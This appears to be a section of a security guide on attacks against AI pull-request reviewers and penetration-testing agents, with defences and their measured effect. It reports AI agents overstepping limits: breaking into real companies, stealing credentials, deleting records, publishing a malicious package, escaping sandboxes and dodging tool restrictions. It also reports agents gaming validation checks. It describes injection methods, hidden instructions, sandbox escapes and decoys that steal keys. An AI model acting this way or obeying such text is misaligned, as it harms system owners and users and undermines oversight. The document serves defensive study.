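Attackers already write code comments aimed at AI reviewers. In March 2026, the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare found scripts on its platform with thousands of lines of comments, in several languages, telling AI auditors that the code was harmless. Cloudflare's *Threat report* (2026) describes a follow-up test in which researchers added similar comments to 100 scripts already known to be malicious or abusive. They tested seven unnamed models on the modified scripts, making 18,400 calls.

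Twenty misleading comments lowered one cheaper model's detection rate from 90% to 67%. The three flagship models did no worse with 20 comments than with none. A thousand comments raised detection in five of the seven models, perhaps because so much reassurance looked suspicious.

Cloudflare also reports a "bypass zone" where comments make up less than 1% of a file and detection is 53%, compared with 67% for the original scripts. This may be largely an effect of file size. A given number of comments takes up a smaller share of a larger file, and the models caught only 17.6% of the largest scripts even without added comments. In scripts under 100 kilobytes, adding 20 comments raised detection from 94.1% to 99.0%. The test had no harmless scripts, so it can't show whether the comments made the models better at spotting abuse or just more likely to flag any script.

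*SEVRA-BENCH* (Melo, Fogliato and colleagues, 2026) tested newer code reviewers with 15 kinds of misleading description. Like Alexopoulos and colleagues, the researchers reversed real security fixes. They kept each code change the same while varying the description. The reviewers could search the repository, but their instructions did not mention security. The researchers found a large gap between proprietary and open models.

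Results also depended on the type of flaw. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 scored above 80% for database and code injection on a measure that counts a rejection only if the reviewer identifies the actual vulnerability. They scored 30% and 20% for use-after-free, an error in which a program uses memory it has already released. These rates don't apply to ordinary code review, because every pull request was malicious and Melo and colleagues kept only those that had fooled at least one of two cheaper reviewers.

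The most recent test suggests that persuasion has become less effective. *Adaptive Code Revision Attacks on AI Pull Request Reviewers* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared text and comment attacks, including adaptive ones, with attacks that change the code itself. Changing the code succeeded 2.5 times as often as the best text or comment attack against Claude Sonnet 5, and 12.5 times as often against GPT-5.5. Because a success rate cannot exceed 100%, the best text or comment attack succeeded at most 40% of the time against Sonnet 5 and 8% against GPT-5.5. By comparison, refined descriptions had got 28 of 29 initially rejected changes past the older reviewers.

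Better models may not be the only reason. Gong and colleagues let their reviewers run the code and gave attackers five rounds, whereas Alexopoulos and colleagues did not let Claude Code run anything and allowed ten revisions. Whatever the reason, a company that removes all persuasive text from a pull request still has to deal with attackers who change the code.

### How well the defences work

The studies measured different things, so each row below is best read on its own.

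| Defence | Study | Without the defence | With the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the description | Alexopoulos and colleagues | 17 of 17 attacks passed Claude Code; 15 of 16 passed CodeRabbit | 5 of 17 and 11 of 16 not rejected |
| Remove the description, commit message and comments | Alexopoulos and colleagues | Same attacks | 1 of 17 and 3 of 16 not rejected |
| Strip comments | Thornton | 92.5% of flaws found | 93.2% found |
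| Tell the model to distrust comments | Thornton | 14 flaws newly missed | 4 newly missed |
| Tell the model to distrust all surrounding text | Shahriar and colleagues | Flaws hidden: GPT-5.2 33%, Gemini 45%, Claude 16%, Llama 3.3 97% | 9%, 6%, 25% and 69% |
| Supply SAST findings | Thornton | 92.5% of flaws found | 96.9% found |

Removing all the text is the defence with the strongest evidence. The four changes that still got through were the same four that had passed with a bland description, so the persuasive text no longer had any effect. Removing only the description was much less effective, especially for CodeRabbit, because the commit message and comments could contain the same argument. Alexopoulos and colleagues tested the defence only on malicious changes. They did not measure how many ordinary bugs a reviewer would miss, or how many false alarms it would raise, if it did not know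 what a change was for.

Thornton advises against stripping comments because it lowered DeepSeek Chat's detection rate from 93% with deceptive comments to 89%. This is weak evidence of harm, because the model also scored 89% on uncommented code, and Thornton treats the gap between that score and the 93% as chance in the main analysis. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 scored higher after comments were stripped. Cloudflare recommends removing comments but gives no measurement of how well this works.

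A warning is easy to add, but its effect depends on the model. The stronger of the two warnings that Shahriar and colleagues tried helped GPT-5.2 and Gemini a great deal, but the attack on Claude became more successful. Even with that warning, the attack hid at least 39% of the caught flaws from every open model. A company that relies on a warning therefore has to test it on the model it uses and repeat the test when the supplier changes the model.

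Supplying SAST findings gave Thornton's best result and needed no extra model calls. The test favoured this defence, since Thornton had confirmed that conventional scanners could detect all the flaws. The averages for the defences also appear to include comments that Thornton tried only on an easier subset of programs, while the 92.5% baseline does not.

The test included no clean code, so it is also unclear how often the model would have endorsed a scanner's mistake. Shahriar and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged 32 percentage points more of the fixed functions when told that an automated analysis had marked them vulnerable than when told it had marked them safe. At the payments company, where 950 of the scanner's 1,000 monthly alerts are false, that tendency could create a lot of work.

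Reviewing the code twice, once with its comments and once without, keeps the useful context. Thornton counted a flaw as found if either review reported it, which gave a detection rate of 96.1% at twice the price. The payments company could extend this to descriptions and commit messages by including only the code in the first review. A person would then look at any serious finding from that review, even if the second review dismissed it based on the contractor's explanation. Double review would also produce more false alarms, so Thornton suggests keeping it for critical code such as logins, encryption and payments.

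## Prompt injection that takes over a reviewing agent

A misleading description can get a bad code change approved. Prompt injection can do more damage, because the agent follows the attacker's instructions and may be able to run commands, read private files and post in public. The attacker only needs a way to submit text that the agent will read, not a company account or password.

### From pull request to action

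Suppose the payments company also publishes a small open-source library that online shops use to connect to its service. Anyone with a GitHub account can propose a change to the library, and an AI agent reviews every proposal automatically. An outsider can't alter the main copy or see the company's credentials, but the review runs on a machine that holds both those credentials and the outsider's text.

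| Step | What the outsider controls | What authority is present |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The outsider opens a pull request | The title, the description and the changed files | None |
| 2. GitHub starts the review on a runner, a temporary virtual machine | When the review starts | An access token for the repository and, depending on the settings, keys to other services |
| 3. The runner downloads the project with the proposed change applied | Any file in the change | By default, the download step saves the token in the project folder |
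| 4. The agent's software assembles the text that the model will read | The title, the description and sometimes instruction files | The owner's instructions, in the same text |
| 5. The model reads the text and asks to use tools | The model's requests, if the injection works | The software carries out the requests with whatever access the runner has |
| 6. The agent comments, approves or changes files | What the agent posts, if the injection works | The agent's right to write to the repository |

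Untrusted text gains authority in steps 4 and 5. In step 4, the outsider's words enter the same prompt as the owner's, and the model cannot reliably tell them apart. In step 5, the software treats the model's output as a decision and acts on it. Microsoft's threat intelligence team found this pattern across vendors whose products work differently. A conventional scanner also goes through the first three steps, but it never treats a sentence in a pull request as an instruction.

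### Instruction files that arrive with a contribution

A coding agent loads an instruction file from the project, named CLAUDE.md for Claude Code, AGENTS.md for Codex and GEMINI.md for Gemini. Owners use these files to explain a project's conventions, so the agent's software presents them to the model as the owner's instructions before the review begins.

At step 3, however, the runner downloads the project with the outsider's change applied. If that change adds or edits an instruction file, the software loads the outsider's version with the owner's authority, although nobody has merged it.

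Injected instructions are less dangerous in the description of a code change than in an instruction file. The model receives the description as part of the material under review, and many models now refuse to follow instructions that appear there. That refusal comes from the model itself, whereas the surrounding software gives an instruction file its authority, and the model can't identify who wrote the file.

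In one test, Isbarov and colleagues proposed a security module for a web framework. The module compared secret tokens in a way that leaked timing information, which can help an attacker guess a token. They also added an instruction file that excluded such comparisons from the review, on the grounds that another team checked them. Claude's review described the comparisons as properly handled and raised only points unrelated to security. Without the instruction file, Claude reported the flaw.

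GitHub's usual precaution gives only partial protection. A maintainer can choose a setting that withholds the repository's secrets from workflows triggered by an outsider's pull request, so that the outsider's code can't use them. But an instruction file doesn't need to run code, because it steers an agent that already has some access. Under the safer setting, an attacker could still manipulate the review or steal the repository token. The setting did protect the key that the company uses to pay for Gemini. To test stealing that key, the researchers had to switch to the riskier setting that shares secrets, which Google documents with a security warning.

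### Eleven attacks on live workflows

Isbarov and colleagues built GitInject, a system that tests attacks in real GitHub repositories. They tested eleven attacks on five workflows from four providers: Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (Codex), Google (Gemini) and Cline (an open-source coding agent). For each run, GitInject created a new repository, installed the workflow, submitted the attack and let GitHub run everything as it would for a real project. It then checked the result, such as whether a token had appeared in a public comment, and deleted the repository. The researchers ran each attack five times against each model they tried it on.

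Because some attacks apply only to certain workflows, there were 23 combinations to test. Fifteen succeeded against at least one model:

- 5 of 10 attempts to steal credentials
- 5 of 6 attempts to manipulate a review
- 1 of 3 attempts to learn about the owner's other projects
- 4 of 4 attempts to run up the owner's bill

Only one attempt to learn about other projects succeeded. The researchers disguised an issue (a public bug report or request) as a routine diagnostic task, and Cline responded by publicly listing the owner's private repositories.

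The next table shows how many attacks succeeded against each model. It excludes attacks meant to run up the bill and two tests of an older model in Cline.

| Model | Attacks through a description or issue | Attacks through an instruction file |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
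| GPT-5 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |

Six of the nine models resisted every attack in the first column, but only Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 also resisted the instruction files. They were the newest models tested from their makers, but this doesn't show that progress will solve the problem, since Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most capable Gemini model in the test, followed both files. The experiment can't show whether the two models resisted because of greater capability, different training or the instructions their makers supply.

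The same request to steal the Gemini key failed in all five runs against each Gemini model when it came in the description, and succeeded in all five when it came in the instruction file.

In a smaller test, changing an attack's wording made no difference. The researchers had a model write ten paraphrases of each of two attacks and tried them on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Every paraphrase worked when placed in an instruction file, and none worked when placed in a description.

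The researchers also tried two Claude Code attacks on GitLab and Hugging Face, two other platforms for sharing code and models, using workflows they had written. Attacks through instruction files succeeded in all five runs on both platforms. Attacks through descriptions failed on GitLab, as they had on GitHub, but on Hugging Face they stole the token in all five runs and manipulated the review in one. The researchers suspect that the Hugging Face agent gives descriptions the same authority as instruction files, but they did not inspect it.

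#### Why simulators gave different answers

AgentDojo, InjecAgent and ToolEmu, the three simulators that missed most or all of the working attacks, give the agent imitation tools. When a hijacked model searched for the saved token, the imitation tool returned nothing, because no real download step had saved one. The simulator then recorded the attack as a failure, even though the model had done what the attacker wanted.

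AgentDojo also predicted that some attacks would succeed when the real runner prevented them by hiding a credential from the agent's commands or blocking connections to outside servers. None of the three was built to imitate GitHub's runners, and one that included these details might predict outcomes more accurately.

Live testing can also rule out an attack that looks convincing. Claude Sonnet 4.5 suggested one that used a failed test's error log to make an agent replace a published version of the software. The attack worked five times out of five from the repository owner's account, but the workflow never started from an outsider's account because GitHub leaves out information that the workflow checks for.

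#### What five runs can show

Every attack on GitHub either succeeded in all five runs against a given model or failed in all five. That looks decisive, but five runs are few. When an attack fails in all *n* runs, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval that the researchers used is

z² / (n + z²), where z = 1.96.

For five runs, this gives an upper limit of 3.84 / 8.84, or 43.4%, so an attack that failed all five times could still have a true success rate above two in five. An attack that works one time in ten has a 59% chance of failing five times in a row, and an attacker can keep submitting pull requests. It would take 73 failures in a row to bring the upper limit below 5%. Likewise, five successes out of five are compatible with a true success rate as low as 56.6%.

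The results also cover only the attacks the researchers tried. The researchers told the providers about the flaws before publishing, so some of these configurations may have changed since.

### Stolen credentials, suppressed findings and larger bills

An attacker can steal a credential only if the agent can reach it, read it and send it somewhere the attacker can see. A company can stop the attack by blocking any one of these steps. Theft also leaves evidence, such as a key in a public comment, but a search can miss it. In a laboratory test, Microsoft got an agent to alter a key slightly before revealing it, and GitHub's scanner for leaked secrets did not recognise it.

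An injection that suppresses a finding is harder to block because the agent still reads the code and posts a review as usual, but leaves out a warning it should have included. Removing the agent's ability to run commands doesn't help, because the attack doesn't use commands. A simple program can't detect the missing warning either, because a correct review of safe code looks the same.

Isbarov and colleagues had this problem when they scored their own tests. They could check for stolen tokens automatically, but to check for suppressed findings they used a language model as a judge and then read every verdict themselves. They also knew which flaw they had planted, whereas the payments company would not know what to look for.

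Attackers can also waste the owner's money. In GitInject's version, the attacker fills a pull request's description up to GitHub's limit of 65,536 characters and gets the agent to write a very long answer. The agent's software sends the whole conversation to the model again at each step, so the owner pays for the description several times. One such pull request cost $1.11 with Claude Opus 4.7, or $0.32 if the model refused to write the long answer. A hundred would cost between $32 and $111 if the platform didn't limit them.

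These sums are negligible for a payments company but might be noticeable for a volunteer project. The attack succeeded in all four workflows tested, including against models that resisted the researchers' other attacks. The injected instructions only call for more of the agent's normal work, so they contain little that would trigger a refusal.

Isbarov and colleagues also describe an untested variant in which an attacker submits material that breaks the model provider's rules, hoping the provider will suspend the owner's key. Reviews would then stop, and the maintainers might mistake the failures for a temporary fault.

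### Demonstrations against agents in use

The best-known demonstration is *Comment and Control*, which the security researcher Aonan Guan published in April 2026 after working with researchers at Johns Hopkins University. It describes attacks on Claude Code Security Review, a dedicated security reviewer, and on two more general agents, Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's Copilot coding agent.

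Instructions in a pull request's title made the Claude reviewer collect credentials from the runner and publish them as a "security finding". The Gemini agent posted its own key in a public comment. Copilot had more protection, including a filter for sensitive data, a scanner for leaked secrets and a firewall, but Guan got past all three. The filter covered only some of the programs on the machine, the scanner didn't recognise encoded secrets, and the firewall allowed traffic to GitHub, where the agent published the data as part of a pull request.

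The Copilot attack required the victim to assign an issue to the agent. The attacker hid the instructions in a part of the issue that GitHub doesn't display, so the victim saw only a harmless request.

All three vendors confirmed the findings. Anthropic rated its flaw critical, paid $100 and blocked the one command Guan had used. It told him that the tool was "not designed to be hardened against prompt injection". Google paid $1,337. Guan told SecurityWeek that Google had added warnings to Gemini's instructions without removing any tools (*Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*, 2026). GitHub closed the report as a known issue, reopened it when Guan supplied more evidence, and paid $500.

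The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* reports that none of the three companies published a security advisory or requested a CVE, the standard public identifier for a vulnerability. This matters because companies often keep a tool at one version and rely on such notices to learn when to update.

Microsoft soon found another way to reach the key in Anthropic's general-purpose Claude Code Action. Anthropic had isolated the tool that runs commands but not the tool that reads files, so an agent could read the key from a system file. Microsoft reported the gap on 29 April, and Anthropic closed it on 5 May.

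*GitLost* (Levi, July 2026) describes an attack by the security company Noma on GitHub's Agentic Workflows, which let teams instruct an agent in plain English. Noma posted an issue in a public repository, worded as a routine request from a sales executive. The agent fetched a file from a private repository and posted its contents in a public comment. GitHub's guardrails were meant to prevent this, but a small change in wording got around them.

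Noma used its own repositories, and the attack depended on the agent being able to both read the organisation's private repositories and comment in public. Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) therefore calls the workflow misconfigured. That seems fair, but the mistake is easy to make because an agent that answers questions about a company's code is more useful when it can read more of it. The Next Web's *‘GitLost’* reported that there was no code fix and that GitHub had not documented the problem.

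The attack that reached furthest was on an agent that OpenAI used to label new issues in the public Codex repository. In *Backdooring the next release of Codex through GitHub Action pipeline exploit chaining*, Worty and Madder (2026) describe how an injected instruction let them run code inside the agent's sandbox, an isolated area meant to contain it. They escaped from the sandbox, and Antipov (2026) reports in *Песочница Codex не удержала ИИ-агента* that the agent then took GitHub tokens from the runner's memory.

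Worty and Madder then tampered with a shared cache, which stores files so that later jobs can reuse them. That gave them control of the pipeline that publishes Codex, a package with millions of downloads a month. They say a real attacker could have used that control to tamper with a future release. OpenAI allowed them to publish their account.

### The Cline compromise

A similar weakness had contributed to a real incident nine months earlier. In December 2025, Cline's maintainers set up a Claude agent to sort incoming issues. The agent had no security role. Anyone with a GitHub account could trigger it, and it could run commands.

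The agent could read the repository and write to issues but could not change the code. However, it shared a cache with the job that published nightly versions of Cline. An attacker who controlled the agent could push the legitimate files out of the cache and replace them with their own. The nightly job would then run the attacker's files with access to the keys needed to publish Cline.

In *Clinejection*, Adnan Khan (2026) reports that he told Cline about the flaw on 1 January and followed up several times without getting a useful reply. He published his findings on 9 February. Cline removed the agent within 30 minutes and began replacing its keys, but deleted the wrong publishing token and left the exposed one active. On 17 February, someone used that token to publish an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line tool.

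The unauthorised version installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source program, on users' computers without their permission. This version was available for about eight hours. The security company StepSecurity counted roughly 4,000 downloads, according to The Hacker News's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems* (2026). Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) found no malicious code and no access to user data, and described the effect on users as low.

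The harm was real but limited, and prompt injection's role in it is less certain. Khan found signs that somebody had tampered with Cline's cache between 31 January and 3 February. He considers the issue agent the most obvious way in, but could not confirm that the intruder used it.

Microsoft also saw people place hidden instructions in issues on public repositories. In one case, an agent added malicious code to a documentation page and prepared a pull request with the change. Microsoft believes the person was testing the attack on a copy of the project, and does not report that anyone merged the change.

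### What the defences stop and what they cost

Isbarov and colleagues tested defences against the nine attacks that arrive through pull requests. They also gave each protected workflow five ordinary tasks, such as finding vulnerable code or checking a repair, to see how much useful work it could still do.

| Defence | Attacks that still succeed | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 of 9 | 5 of 5 |
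| Stop the download step from saving the token | 6 of 9 | 5 of 5 |
| Restrict the agent's tools | 5 of 9 | 4 of 5 |
| Remove Markdown files, the format of the instruction files, before the review | 3 of 9 | 4 of 5 |
| Review only trusted authors' changes | 0 of 9 | 4 of 5 |
| Let the agent advise but not merge | 9 of 9 | 4 of 5 |
| Combine the first three defences | 2 of 9 | 4 of 5 |
| Combine the first three and review only trusted authors | 0 of 9 | 3 of 5 |

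The first defence takes one line of configuration and caused no task failures in these tests, so any project can use it, but it protects only the repository token. Restricting tools also stopped the tested theft of the Gemini key, but it did not stop any of the four attacks on the review's judgment. It also made one task fail, because that task needed to run commands.

Removing the Markdown files stopped every attack through an instruction file. It also hides legitimate documentation from the reviewer, and it may not work for long, because Gemini can load commands from another type of file and Claude's software supports custom tools written in Python or TypeScript. The researchers didn't test attacks through these routes. They recommend excluding any file that can configure the agent if it comes from an untrusted contribution, but the providers decide which files can do this, and the list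 grows with new releases.

The trusted-author filter stopped all nine attacks because they all came from outsiders, and it blocks the agent from reviewing outsiders' contributions. That makes the agent much less useful to a project that depends on those contributions. The filter also wouldn't stop the payments company's dishonest contractor, whose name would be on the trusted list.

By the researchers' scoring, limiting the agent to giving advice stopped none of the attacks. It does prevent the agent from merging a bad change by itself, which could matter a great deal. But a person would still receive a review without the warning, and the agent could still reveal a credential.

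Isbarov and colleagues recommend combining the first three defences for projects that accept outside contributions. This combination doesn't stop two of the attacks, the description that manipulates the review and the one that runs up the bill. The test included only five ordinary tasks, so the loss of one is a rough measure of how much the defences disrupt normal use, and a company would need to try them on its own work.

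Under Microsoft's "Rule of Two", a workflow should never combine all three of untrusted input, access to secrets or sensitive systems, and the ability to change things or communicate externally. A review agent for public contributions has to read untrusted text and usually has to post a comment, so it should not have access to secrets or sensitive systems. The agent in GitLost broke this rule because it could read private code and reply to strangers in public.

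Applying the rule takes some care because an agent can have access to credentials that nobody meant to give it. Cline's agent had few permissions, but it shared a cache with a job that had many. Cline has since stopped using caches in jobs that handle publishing credentials and replaced its long-lived npm publishing tokens with credentials tied to a particular workflow. It now also checks that cancelled keys have stopped working, because the dashboard it relied on in February did not show the exposed token.

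Guan recommends listing the few tools an agent may use and blocking everything else. Anthropic's first fix instead blocked only one command, and Guan points out that another common command could reveal the same information. Microsoft also suggests telling the model that everything in an issue or pull request is untrusted, but only as an extra layer that will stop simple attacks and no others.

A company can also require a maintainer's approval each time before the agent reviews an outsider's change. Refusing approval prevents these attacks because the agent never runs, but an approved review carries the same risks as before. At the payments company, the maintainer would therefore need to check whether the pull request adds or edits an instruction file before approving the review.

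## Dynamic testing against a hostile or fragile target

Whoever controls a running application has far more influence over an agent testing it than an outsider who submits a pull request has over an agent reviewing it. The outsider can show the reviewing agent a few pieces of text, while the testing agent reads a new response from the application after almost every action and uses it to choose the next action.

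### The testing loop

At the payments company, the testing agent starts with the staging server's address and the passwords of two test customers. The model makes a plan, such as checking whether one customer can read the other's invoices, and sends a request. It reads the response and decides whether to continue, try something else or give up. This repeats until the agent finishes its plan or uses up its budget, and then the agent writes a report.

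A full penetration test, in which testers attack a system with its owner's permission, runs this loop many times. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) lists the phases of a test as reconnaissance, scanning, exploitation, gaining higher privileges, moving to other machines and reporting.

The agent often can't see the server's code or logs, so it learns about the target mainly from its responses. Outsiders may have written some of the text in those responses. The staging database might contain messages copied from real customers, or an intruder might have taken over the server. If a company tests a supplier's portal before buying it, the supplier controls every response.

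A hostile target can waste the agent's effort or feed it false results. It can also get the agent to act against the tester's own machine, where the agent can usually run commands.

### Traps that use up the agent's effort

Most of the evidence comes from researchers who wanted to stop attackers' agents. *Hacking Back the AI-Hacker* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) presented Mantis, which adds decoys to a real server. The decoys included a file server that accepted anonymous logins and a login page with an obvious database flaw. When an agent broke into a decoy, Mantis hid instructions in the response where a person viewing it wouldn't see them.

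In one mode, called a tarpit, the instructions sent the agent into a fake file system with endless folders, whose names suggested passwords and backups. The researchers never saw an agent turn back once inside. Mantis could also list thousands of folders at a time, which made each call to the model more expensive, especially for an agent that copied recent results into every new prompt.

Mantis was tested against three agents (PentestGPTAuto, AutoPenAgent and HackingBuddyGPT) on three very easy practice machines, mainly with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and each setup was run ten times. Without Mantis, the agents broke into the target in 60% to 100% of runs. With Mantis, they did so in fewer than 3% of runs, and Mantis trapped the agent or took over its machine in about 95%. The easy machines made the test harder for Mantis, because an agent could reach the real flaw in a few steps. When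 Mantis failed, it was usually because the agent botched its attack on the decoy and moved on to a real service.

A tarpit could give a legitimate tester a misleadingly clean report. The payments company's agent might use up its whole budget in fake folders and never reach the vulnerable search page. With a decoy login page, the agent would instead report a serious flaw in a page that protects nothing. A company's own decoys can cause both errors in its tests, so its testers need to know where the decoys are.

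### Attacks on the tester's machine

In its other mode, Mantis got the agent to download and run a program that gave the defender control of the agent's machine. This worked slightly more reliably than the tarpit because the agent had to obey only once. Instructions that seemed to help the agent finish its attack worked better than ones that told it to ignore its earlier orders.

In *Cybersecurity AI*, Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning (2025) tested the same danger in CAI, an open-source framework for security agents from Mayoral-Vilches's company, Alias Robotics. A malicious web server returned pages with instructions disguised as evidence of a vulnerability. They tried 14 variants of the attack ten times each, and 128 of the 140 attempts succeeded, in about 20 seconds on average. In one variant, the agent sent its own machine's settings to the server, including an API key, which a program uses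 to access a paid service. CAI already labelled web content as data, but the researchers suspect that the label made the content look more trustworthy.

The researchers then added four layers of defence. CAI could run its commands in a container, which separates a program from the rest of the machine. Filters checked web responses, blocked suspicious scripts and examined the agent's inputs and outputs. With these defences, none of 140 attempts succeeded. But one filter looked for a phrase from the researchers' own attacks, so the result is weak evidence that the defences would stop attacks worded differently. The researchers call the protection fragile.

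A more recent experiment shows how much the outcome depends on the choice of agent and model. In *AgentTrap*, Wang, Yu and Sun (2026) built a decoy that uses a language model to generate its responses. The decoy appears easier to exploit as an agent keeps probing, and eventually prompts the agent for an API key as if the attack required one. They tested eight agents, each with two models, on a web application with one real database flaw and one decoy, and ran each pairing three times.

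| Agents and models | Runs that exploited the real flaw, without AgentTrap | Runs that exploited the real flaw, with AgentTrap | Runs that gave up an API key, with AgentTrap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIDA, Claude Code and PentestGPT, with Claude Opus 4.8 or Sonnet 5 | 17 of 18 | 16 of 18 | 0 of 18 |
| pentest-ai, PentAGI and Strix, with DeepSeek-V4-Flash or Pro | 18 of 18 | 17 of 18 | 0 of 18 |
| CAI and PentestAgent, with DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 6 of 6 | 5 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
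| CAI and PentestAgent, with DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 5 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| All | 46 of 48 (95.8%) | 38 of 48 (79.2%) | 9 of 48 (18.8%) |

The averages combine two very different groups. Six of the eight agents never gave up a key and almost always found the real flaw. CAI and PentestAgent, when running on the smaller DeepSeek model, gave up the key every time and never exploited the real flaw. A legitimate tester using either setup would have lost a credential and received a report that missed a serious vulnerability.

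CAI leaked its key in five of six runs, even though its instructions included checking responses for malicious content. The Claude models recognised the request as an attempt to steal a credential and refused. Strix was safe because its tools run in a sandbox that can't reach the key, so the key would be protected even if the model obeyed the decoy.

### How far this applies to legitimate testers

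A legitimate tester's agent reads responses the same way an attacker's does, so the same tricks can work on it. The tester has some advantages, such as the ability to check the agent's claims against the source code and the server's logs. But the tester may also have more to lose. The machine that runs the payments company's agent might hold company passwords and a list of unfixed vulnerabilities.

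An intruder on the staging server could also watch the agent return before every release and prepare for its next visit. Mantis and AgentTrap put their instructions only in decoys to avoid disturbing real users, but a hostile application could put such instructions on any page. The published success rates are therefore only a rough guide to the risk for a legitimate tester.

### Agents that leave the authorised target

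A testing agent can also do harm when nobody is trying to deceive it. In July 2026, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its cybersecurity tests and found six in which Claude had broken into the systems of real organisations. In these tests, Claude had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of text. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Claude was told that there was no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it open.

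In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching its fictional target and found a real company with the same name. It took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In September, Anthropic added that the model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the main public source of Python software, and 15 real systems installed it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's credentials to get further into its systems. In the sixth run, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

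Anthropic at first described these incidents as closer to operational failures than to model failures, because the models had received false information about the internet. It changed its view in September, when it also disclosed a fourth incident. Its researchers had replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with clearer signs that the systems were real. The model acknowledged a greater chance of harm but kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous.

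Opus 4.7's failure is more relevant to ordinary security testing. In its reasoning, the model identified the company as real, but it treated the company as part of the exercise because it was reachable from the network and the name matched. None of the original instructions specified which systems were in scope. When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

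Newer models do better, but not well enough to rely on. Anthropic built an exercise that a model could solve only by going outside the stated scope. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. These figures come from simulations, and the models in the original incidents ran without the safeguards Anthropic puts on its released products. A company using a released model should therefore face a lower risk.

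Other developers' agents have done similar things. Anthropic conducted its July review in response to OpenAI disclosing that its own models had escaped an isolated test environment through an unknown vulnerability and reached Hugging Face's live systems. In August, the UK AI Security Institute reported 19 unauthorised actions by Anthropic and OpenAI agents in its own cyber tests (Abdullahi, 2026, *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions*). eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* reports that the institute had deliberately turned on internet access in the case involving Mythos 5. The institute found no escape from the sandbox and no resulting harm.

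Agents also work around restrictions in less dramatic ways. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases where Claude ran commands on a server through a basic software flaw, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, or reached data that required a token or payment. Claude also used link-shortening services to get around limits in its web-fetching tool. Anthropic found minimal real-world impact but cut live web access in all its internal tests, as Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*.

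### Proving that a reported flaw is real

Like the payments company's alert filter, testing agents raise many false alarms because real flaws are rare. If only one of an agent's 10,000 attempts exposes a vulnerability, a model that judges 99% of the results correctly would still raise about 100 false alarms.

Running commands doesn't by itself rule out false positives. Dolan-Gavitt's 2025 talk *AI Agents for Offsec with Zero False Positives* described an agent that seemed to have read a server's password file but, because of a mistake in its command, had read the file on its own machine.

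Dolan-Gavitt's company, XBOW, therefore makes the agent supply evidence and has ordinary code check it. One method is to plant a canary, a string practically impossible to guess, where an attacker shouldn't be able to read it. If the agent returns the string, it must have reached that place. XBOW planted canaries in thousands of publicly available applications and attacked each one 100 times for each type of flaw. The project led to 174 vulnerability reports, with a backlog of about 650 more issues.

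Some flaws can be checked without planting anything. If the agent reports that it can send commands to a database, the checking code can require the agent to supply two requests that should make the database pause for different lengths of time. The code then sends the requests itself and measures the delays.

Such checks can have flaws too. XBOW's agents found three ways to satisfy a check for malicious scripts without finding a real vulnerability. In one case, the checking code didn't confirm that the agent had supplied an ordinary web address. Canaries are harder to cheat, but retrieving one doesn't prove a vulnerability if the product is meant to allow that access. Some home storage devices, for instance, deliberately let their users read any file.

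A stricter check also rejects more real findings. To confirm that an agent can read files on a server, XBOW could accept one request that returns a well-known system file, or require a script that retrieves any file by name. The script is stronger proof, but an agent that finds a real flaw might still fail to write one.

The payments company's invoice flaw is hard to check for automatically because the checking program needs rules for which customer is allowed to see what. A person can get around this by planting a canary in the second test customer's invoice and asking the agent to find it from the first customer's account. XBOW used manually planted canaries this way to confirm that an agent had bypassed the access rules in Redmine, a project management application. The method works for flaws that reveal information, but it wouldn't show that a customer can change someone else's invoice.

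A hostile target can undermine these checks too. An intruder who controls the staging server can read the canary and hand it to the agent, or delay a response to imitate a database flaw. Repeating the request doesn't help if the same intruder answers it. The company would need to reproduce the finding on a clean copy of any server that may be compromised.

### Flaws the agent never reached

Validation improves precision but doesn't measure recall. Suppose the staging application has 20 flaws and the agent reports eight, all of which pass validation. Precision is 100% and recall is 40%. If the agent's login expires early in the next run, it might report only two flaws. Precision is still 100%, but recall has fallen to 10%, and the company might take the shorter report as a sign that the application has become more secure.

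Benchmarks give only a rough idea of how much an agent misses. In a review of 81 papers, He and colleagues concluded that exercises in which an agent must retrieve a hidden piece of text tend to overestimate its ability on real systems. In one benchmark they cite, the creators found 71 cases of memorisation, and success fell by 29% after these were removed. In another, from 2025, every agent scored zero on tasks behind a web application firewall, a filter that blocks suspicious requests. Current models are much stronger, but a firewall can still stop an agent from reaching a flaw that a more patient attacker would.

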